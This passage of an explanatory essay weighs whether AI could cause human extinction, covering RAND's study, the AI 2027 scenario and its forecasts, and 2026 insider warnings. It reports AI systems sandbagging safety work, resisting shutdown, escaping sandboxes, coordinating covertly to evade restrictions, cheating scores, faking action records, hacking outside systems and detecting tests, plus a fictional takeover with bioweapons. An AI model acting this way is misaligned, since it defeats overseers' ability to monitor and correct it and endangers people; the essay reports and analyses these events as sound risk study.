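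Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by mistake. But Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that a malfunction alone could cause people to lose control of AI, even if its aims were the right ones. They also distinguish between degrees of losing control, from events that people can easily contain to human extinction. A malfunction could plausibly start a war or black out a continent, but it is much harder to see how one could kill everyone, because finding every isolated village takes persistence and planning.

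However, extinction could be a side effect of something an AI did on purpose, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. RAND's first requirement excludes this possibility, which is a gap in the study. But an AI could cover the Earth with power plants only if it had an enormous industry that ran without people, so this route depends on an automated economy even more than the others do. The AI 2027 scenario describes how such an economy might be built.

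This makes an economic collapse an unlikely first step in an AI's plan to cause human extinction. Until machines could replace human workers, a collapse that closed power stations and chip factories would harm the AI too. The AI would do better to help the economy grow and become more automated. An AI that was reckless, or that served a reckless person, would not have this reason for restraint, but it would also be less likely to succeed in killing everyone.

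### Where people could break the chain

Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps between a first failure and the end of humanity. An AI does something harmful, the effects spread, and people fail to stop them. The damage grows into a catastrophe for all of civilisation, and the survivors then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step requires its own evidence, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate how likely any of them is.

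A failure could begin in one power grid. Telephones and computer networks need electricity, and deliveries of food and medicine need those networks. If engineers can't communicate, they take longer to restore the power, and the networks stay down longer. Backup generators, separate communications and staff who can work by hand would each help stop the failure from spreading. But safeguards that all rely on the same network may fail together, so having several can give less protection than it appears to.

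Switching off the AI would often stop the chain of events leading to extinction, but people would have to notice the danger in time and know which systems are involved. If hospitals and banks depend on the AI, the people in charge may hesitate to switch it off. Switching it off also won't undo damage that has already spread to other systems.

It would be easier to act before anything goes wrong. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI only the permissions it needs for its task. In RAND crisis exercises about a robot insurgency, participants wanted a detailed response plan written in advance, tougher infrastructure, and faster ways to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful heat-trapping gases and watching more closely for pandemics. These measures would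 help whether the attacker was an AI or a person. He opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people would lose too many benefits in order to avoid a very uncertain danger.

The chain is most useful for thinking about accidents and human misuse, where an extra barrier has a good chance of stopping whatever got past the others. A superintelligence could study all the barriers beforehand and plan around them. It could also keep attacking while survivors tried to rebuild, whereas most disasters eventually end. Against such an AI, breaking the chain early would therefore matter more than preparing to recover.

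### Marcus's objection and the chess reply

Marcus argues that even a superintelligent AI with a motive to kill people would need a way to kill all of them, and that believers in AI doom have never explained one "with nuance and sophistication". He says this would remain a problem even if nobody could unplug the machines.

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still win a conflict if they came to outnumber humans, controlled more resources and worked together. He explains how humanity could be defeated, but Marcus is asking about extinction, and a defeat could leave many people alive.

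The usual reply to Marcus is Soares's comparison with chess, in which a beginner can be sure of losing to Magnus Carlsen without knowing how. The Existential Risk Observatory similarly objects that RAND's researchers chose three methods and tried to predict what a much cleverer mind would do with them. One reader of the Observatory's reply answered that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy that would work.

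The chess comparison shows that people's failure to think of a way for AI to kill everyone is weak evidence that there isn't one. But it doesn't prove that such a way exists, because some chess positions can't be won. With only a king and a bishop against a lone king, even the best player can't force checkmate. Whether an AI could kill every human depends on what is physically possible as well as on how clever the AI is, and the comparison assumes that killing everyone is physically possible.

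RAND's study is the best available evidence on whether AI could kill every human, and it supports Marcus less than he might expect. The researchers began as sceptics, but they found one method that could physically kill everyone and another that they couldn't rule out. They did not find a convincing account of how an AI would carry out either method, so Marcus's demand for an explanation is still fair.

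## The AI 2027 scenario of an economic boom followed by extinction

An AI that meant to outlive humanity would need an industry that runs without people. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could get one with help from governments and investors. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. They and three co-authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, drawing on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario starts in mid-2025 and splits into two endings in October 2027. In one, nearly everyone dies within hours in mid-2030, during the greatest economic boom in history.

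The title refers to the year the team thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which each of them thought AGI as likely as not, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland later explained this difference more prominently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that he thought events would probably move more slowly. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific claims to dispute.

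### From automated coding to a robot economy

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, a model named Agent-1 helps it improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. The wider economy changes less. By the end of 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others, junior programmers are struggling, and the stock market has risen 30 percent in a year.

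In March 2027 Agent-3 automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. OpenBrain keeps the model to itself, which delays the job losses. In July it releases a cheaper version that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, and investors pour billions into start-ups. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, and points to a historic stock-market boom.

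By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Its training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, so it aims to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to test Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety work, as though it had been doing that work badly on purpose. The company's safety researchers write a memo about this and other warning signs. Somebody leaks the memo to *The New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. China, which stole an earlier model in February, is only two months behind.

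In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to it instead of to people. Agent-5 soon advises most senior American officials. By December 2027 output is growing rapidly, and that month is probably the last when people could have kept control. In 2028 Agent-5 is released to the public and many people lose their jobs, but tax revenue rises as fast as output, and government support is so generous that the displaced workers are happy to be replaced. America and China open special economic zones where AI plans the factories and directs the workers who build them. Displaced workers move there for very high wages. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

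In 2029 poverty ends, the Dow Jones share index passes one million, and most people either pretend to work or live on a luxurious basic income. Meanwhile, the American and Chinese AIs have persuaded their governments to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, which secretly serves the AIs it replaced. In mid-2030 the successor releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors, to take the land that people still occupy.

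This sequence satisfies the conditions that RAND's researchers set for extinction, since the AI waits until machines can replace human workers and then hunts down anyone who survives the disease. It also separates three events that people often conflate: permanent disempowerment at the end of 2027, mass unemployment in 2028 and extinction in 2030. The economy does not collapse before the killing. Prosperity helps the AI, because every month of good news makes people trust it more.

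In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, catch the copies telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. They replace it with a weaker system that reasons in English, so people can read its plans. Congress sends displaced workers payments like those made during the Covid pandemic. But superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, both political parties promise a basic income, and a similar robot economy follows. Everyone has enough, but inequality soars, and a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee ever gives up that power, and if it did not, everyone else would be permanently disempowered.

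Most human work disappears in both endings, and survival depends on whether researchers get the AI's aims right. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), even the much longer slowdown that Kokotajlo's team recommended in July 2026 would leave only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

The growth rates are among the weakest parts of the story. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the robot zones could double in about one. They compare this with the conversion of factories in the Second World War, and point out that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But building and running another car factory takes machine tools, computer chips and electricity from many other firms, all of which would have to grow as well. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligences would manage this whole process,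 so the estimate can't show what less capable AI would do to growth.

### How research could become 50 times faster

The dates in the story depend on how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. If AI multiplies the pace of this research by m, a year's progress at the old pace takes 12/m months:

| Date in the scenario | Speed-up (m) | Time for a year's algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
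| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 4 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | 3 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| August 2027 | 25 | 2 weeks |
| September 2027 | 50 | 1 week |

Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate because companies still have to make chips and build data centres. So when algorithmic research is ten times as fast, AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast. Faster research also does not remove the limits on what algorithms can achieve. If human researchers would have reached those limits in five to ten years, researchers working 100 times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

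The main dispute is about work that AI can't speed up. Suppose that a share s of the research continues at the old pace while AI does the rest k times as fast. Then:

Total speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If a fifth of the work cannot be sped up and AI does the rest 10 times faster, research as a whole becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, research would be only 5 times faster, because a fifth of a year's work would still take 2.4 months. For research to become 50 times faster, no more than 2 percent of the original work could be impossible to speed up. That would be hard to achieve because researchers have to test their ideas with experiments that occupy thousands of chips.

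Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for a shortage of computing power. In their scenario, OpenBrain has 300,000 superhuman AI researchers in September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but the shortage limits them to speeding up AI research by a factor of 50. Critics think it would slow them far more. Who is right depends partly on whether better researchers need fewer experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's study suggests that they need somewhat fewer, but it found a 2.3-fold reduction in computing time on eight small problems, which is far from what the scenario requires.

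Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, looks at how much code AI companies write for evidence of whether other work is a strict bottleneck. If it were, faster coding could raise the total amount of code only up to a fixed limit. For example, if other work took half of everyone's time, the amount could at most double. A bigger increase would suggest that the bottleneck is not strict. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. One reader also objected that more code may not mean more progress, because programmers can now test many more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

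METR measured Anthropic's progress more directly, using the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

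However, a doubling can't settle the dispute about bottlenecks. If a fifth of the work couldn't be sped up, AI could still double the overall pace by doing the rest 2.7 times as fast, but the pace could never exceed five times the original. A company with that limit would look much the same today as one with a limit of fifty times.

It is also unclear how much of the research AI can already do by itself. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after it had been given much closer access, METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

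### The criticism of the forecasting model

The scenario's first big milestone is automated coding in early 2027. That date came partly from a model that extended METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model's code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Titotal mainly criticized a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The model gave this curve a large share of the probability.

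If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which never exceeds 10T. If T is five, ten doublings take 33 months, twenty take 44, and the limit is 50. An AI that started with tasks a thousand times shorter would need about ten extra doublings, but it would automate coding only 11 months later. The choice of curve therefore matters far more than how good AI is now, and titotal found little evidence for that choice. Titotal also found that the curve on a graph the team had publicised did not come from the model.

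Lifland accepted some of the errors but defended the idea of an accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that can do one-year tasks may need few new skills to do two-year tasks, whereas going from one week to two may require many. He and his co-authors had also made their forecasts somewhat later than the model's results, to allow for factors the model left out. In July 2025 they announced changes that made the median about a year and a half later, and in December they replaced the graph.

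By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had largely conceded titotal's broader point, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length of task would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite length would, and people disagree strongly about the curve. The team now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The criticism removed much of the support for the original date but gave no better reason to expect a particular later one.

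### How the forecasts moved later and then earlier

The forecasts moved later during the rest of 2025. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

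The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50 percent chance before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

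METR's estimate was their biggest reason. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused about 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of the team's August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speed-up puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

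That lead depends on which developers' models are included. In the scenario, an overall speed-up of 1.7 would correspond to algorithmic research at about 2.4 times the old pace, which OpenBrain reaches around January 2027. By this rougher method, reality is about two months ahead. When METR included models from every developer, it found that progress had become only 1.4 times as fast. AI's contribution would then be about 1.3, a level that OpenBrain passes in the first half of 2026, so reality would be several months behind. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

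Lifland and colleagues projected the new pace forward in several ways. Most of the simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 after they discard every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. The February date deserves the least weight, because it comes from the few remaining runs of a model that had just failed an important test for reasons they have not worked out. The other dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several rely on Anthropic's data or its employees' reports.

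Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also thinks that AI might take over its own improvement in less than a year, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that researchers could hit a bottleneck. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical forum post, predicts that by the end of that year AI will not have fully automated AI research and will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's findings already make the second prediction look doubtful, but the first could easily be right.

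### How the predictions compare with events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent using data up to July. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including that AI assistants for everyday errands would struggle to find users while coding agents became much more useful.

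The individual results behind the average vary widely. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a genuine result from the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the mistaken graph.

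AI's effect on research, the most important factor in the scenario, was also behind schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, and by the end of the year they thought it had only just reached the level they had first assumed. The effect then rose quickly. One of their November calculations assumes that AI was making overall progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, close to the 1.25 that the scenario implies for early that year, and 1.7 times as fast six months later.

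Revenue growth also accelerated. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Real systems are also close to the scenario's in hacking. The scenario's Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers in early 2027, and OpenAI's models had broken into AISI's hardest test network by December 2026.

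This is a good record for such a specific story, but it covers the part that was easier to predict. Kokotajlo and colleagues largely extended existing trends to describe 2025 and 2026. They warn that later progress from automated coding to superhuman ability could be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. Accurate revenue forecasts are no evidence that Agent-4 would turn against its makers or that a robot economy could double in a year.

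### The case that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known opposing account, appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to start using those products, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they had also redesigned their buildings and routines, which took about 40 years.

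Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital. Users and regulators learn from such failures to demand better evidence, which takes time to gather however capable the software is.

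Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors because of better tools and institutions, not better brains. An AI would likewise need access to money, machines or weapons to become powerful, and people could limit that access with audits, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

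Kokotajlo and colleagues accept part of this. Agent-5 gets its factories because officials approve them, and it needs human workers to build the first ones. The disagreement is about how quickly people would hand over control. In *AI 2027*, people hand it over within months because they fear losing to China and the AI's advice keeps turning out well. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they do not address the part of the scenario where the pressure to hurry is strongest.

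Some findings from 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe a difference between how AI performs on tests and in workplaces. METR's evidence of acceleration comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Naam found a wide gap between benchmark estimates and real work inside OpenAI and Google, even though both companies have every reason to use AI well.

Other events are harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Revenue growing at a rate of eight times a year is surprising if adoption takes decades, though customers may be paying for AI without having reorganised their work. AISI's result more directly challenges the distinction between intelligence and power, because a model that can break into a well-protected network can take some kinds of access that nobody has given it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses first, and AISI's test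 had no active defenders. But limits on access will then work only if defenders keep improving as quickly as the models do.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, neither the boom nor the extinction will happen nearly as soon as in *AI 2027*. People would have years to notice and correct dangerous behaviour, though investors who expected a quick boom could lose heavily.

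## The September 2026 warnings from AI company researchers

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic posted their fears about AI on X, whereas in *AI 2027* the public learns what worries OpenBrain's safety researchers only from a leaked memo. Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On Tuesday 8 September he resigned, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Colleagues still at Anthropic backed him, and by the weekend the heads of both companies were calling for slower progress.

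### What the researchers and their bosses said

Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he denied this was a marketing stunt and said executives who sound sensible in the press admit to fear in private. Much of his thread, which CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes at length, is about the race between the companies. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but kept going because they trusted nobody else to build superintelligence responsibly. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

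Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent within ten years. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and he saw no clear sign that it would get one in time. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

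The warnings were about future AI, not the chatbots people already use. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports that Hubinger stressed that current models pose relatively little risk, but he worries about AI improving itself sooner than expected. In an interview for CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon called today's AI safe to use.

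In the same week, Paul Christiano, who had debated economic growth with Yudkowsky in 2021, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, wrote that without better alignment he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that "most people could die" if they did. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and called these numbers subjective beliefs with no precise model behind them.

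Christiano's figures imply that the risk rises after the first year. If there is a 96 percent chance of getting through the first year and an 85 percent chance of getting through all three, the risk over the second and third years, once the first has passed safely, is 1 − 0.85/0.96, or about 11.5 percent. That is roughly 6 percent a year, up from 4 percent in the first. Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade averages only about 1 percent a year, but he was estimating extinction, whereas Christiano was estimating a loss of control that some people might survive. In 2023 Christiano told a podcast that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, as Fortune (2023) reported. He set no deadline then, so the clearest change is in how soon he thinks it could happen.

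Company leaders had begun to say similar things before Coxon resigned. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) took this passage as a sign of growing agreement. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay for the whole industry to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that progress should be slower. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk did too.

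Amodei's warning was far milder than Coxon's. Hundreds of billions of dollars is less than 1 percent of what the world produces in a year, so the botnet would be a disaster but far from an economic collapse, though he expected the damage to grow if AI kept improving without safeguards. He had already described his broader fears in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei discusses AI that turns against people and AI that disrupts the economy as separate dangers, and his forecast of job losses does not depend on people losing control of AI.

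He has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, according to Axios. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he gave the 25 percent figure in 2025 as the chance that things go "really, really badly". That could include a dictatorship or a terrible war, so his number is not directly comparable with Hubinger's.

### What insiders believe and what is true

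Coxon's most quoted sentence is a claim about what people believe, so it could be true even if AI never killed anyone. The evidence for it is fairly good. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names, and a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It is less clear how many of "the people building AI" share the belief. Coxon thought that many at OpenAI did not take the stakes seriously enough. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies hold similar views, but he isn't sure they are a majority. In July, more than 1,100 employees signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, but someone could sign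 it without expecting extinction.

Coxon did not claim to have secret proof that AI could kill everyone by 2030. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what competitive pressure would do later, because companies in a race "have to cut corners". Outsiders can therefore judge the insiders' case largely on publicly known events.

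### What AI systems did in 2026

Amodei's main example was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had loosened their safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. The models found an unknown flaw in the system meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's computers. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had improvised a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided up the work, tried to cheat the scoring system and faked some records of their own actions. Some risked lower scores to help the others, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026).

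OpenAI's agents had earlier turned a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki into another message board, where they left about 18,000 posts and traded ways to get around restrictions. Researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used in this way.

Lambert interprets the swarms as AI agents trying to follow people's instructions, using skills nobody knew they had. A reader replied that, according to the investigators, the agents knew Hugging Face was off limits and sometimes expressed ethical doubts, but that rarely stopped them. Both descriptions fit the events. The agents were trying to get a good test result and were willing to break rules and work together to get it. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a system pursuing a goal will push past obstacles. It doesn't support their further claim that a superintelligence's goals would leave no room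 for people, since nothing about the agents' goal required anyone to die.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. An AI planning to exterminate humanity would need to hide its intentions, perhaps for years, so open recklessness is a different and more manageable problem. It could still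 do a lot of harm if a model mistook a real power grid for a simulation.

In October Anthropic reported a larger collection of smaller failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report this "unacceptable". The delay is more worrying than the tip, because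 a leading company took weeks to notice a weak model doing something obvious.

OpenAI, meanwhile, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due out in October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. *The Wall Street Journal* described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Executives at both companies had been arguing that more capable models also tend to follow their users' intentions better, and GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample. But the testing worked, since OpenAI caught the problem before the public could use the model. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

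Models often detect when they are being tested in this way, which Coxon gave as one of his reasons for leaving and called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass where GPT-6.1 Astra failed. So although failing a test is good evidence of a problem, passing one is weaker evidence of safety.

The strongest evidence about AI's abilities came in December, when two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest test network in every completed run. Both did original security research during the tests, and AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate them "Critical" for hacking, the highest level on OpenAI's scale. This makes Amodei's botnet scenario more believable than it was in September.

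The AI systems involved in the summer's events fell far short of RAND's four requirements for extinction. None aimed to kill anyone. They got into websites, software repositories and company networks, but not into weapons or chemical plants, and the automated industry that an AI could take over hasn't been built yet. Some deceived people, mostly to get better scores, but investigators found them out afterwards. None could have kept running without the companies' data centres and staff. The events therefore bear mainly on two requirements, control of physical systems and deception, and cover only a small part of each.

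The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios repeated that conclusion in September and listed abilities the systems lacked, including long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But the review came out in February, before the attack on Hugging Face and before any model had beaten even AISI's small test network. Its conclusion still looks right in December, because AI systems still cannot plan over months or survive without human help. But in evading oversight and getting into real systems, they are clearly closer to what a loss of control would require than they were when the experts wrote.

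### How much the warnings add to the evidence

Insiders can see models months before anyone else and spend their days watching how those models behave. Their worry about self-improvement gained support in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lambert, who disagrees with them about extinction, admits that many of these researchers bet on AI early and "have been right again and again" about what it would be able to do.

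Others have been wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Lambert thinks the researchers now overestimate self-improvement in a subtler way. He argues that AI is superhuman at mathematics and programming but still limited in intuition and creativity, and that companies are slowed by the need for people to decide what to build and who gets the computers. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps a lot with research but doesn't cause runaway self-improvement. METR's finding is compatible with this.

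A more basic problem is that people who were already worried are more likely to become insiders. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have always presented their company as the safer one, which attracts such people and is part of why Coxon moved there. Suppose an alignment researcher at Anthropic has a 90 percent chance of being alarmed if the danger is real and a 70 percent chance if it isn't. A reader who started with a 5 percent estimate of the danger should raise it only to about 6 percent on learning that one of these researchers is alarmed. A second alarmed researcher would add less, because the two have seen the same models and talked to each other.

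Lambert also says that people at the leading companies, and at Anthropic especially, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. This is an impression from conversations, and many groups with an urgent mission could give a similar one. Still, it would explain how a figure like 10 percent might come to seem ordinary inside a company. Axios suggests that such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, although nobody would accept it from the head of safety at an aircraft maker. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

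The insiders' expertise also covers only part of the question. Hubinger and Marks are well placed to judge whether a future model might deceive its makers, but they have no special knowledge of how a pandemic would reach a Pacific island or how long a power station would run without its engineers. Marcus's demand for an explanation of how AI would kill everyone therefore also applies to the September warnings. Coxon and Hubinger did not predict an economic collapse, and their argument does not require one.

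Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes cyberattacks on infrastructure and AI-assisted biological attacks seriously. He fears that the argument over extinction will lead people to dismiss these nearer dangers. He also thinks the companies are not watching their models closely enough, since OpenAI did not know about some of the hacks for weeks. He and Coxon largely agree on this point, and the public evidence supports it much better than it supports any particular probability of extinction.

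The size of the reaction is not evidence that the warnings are correct. Coxon's post passed 115 million views within about a day. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post got 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about a million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres in the months before Coxon's post. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it.

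### Whether the warnings were marketing

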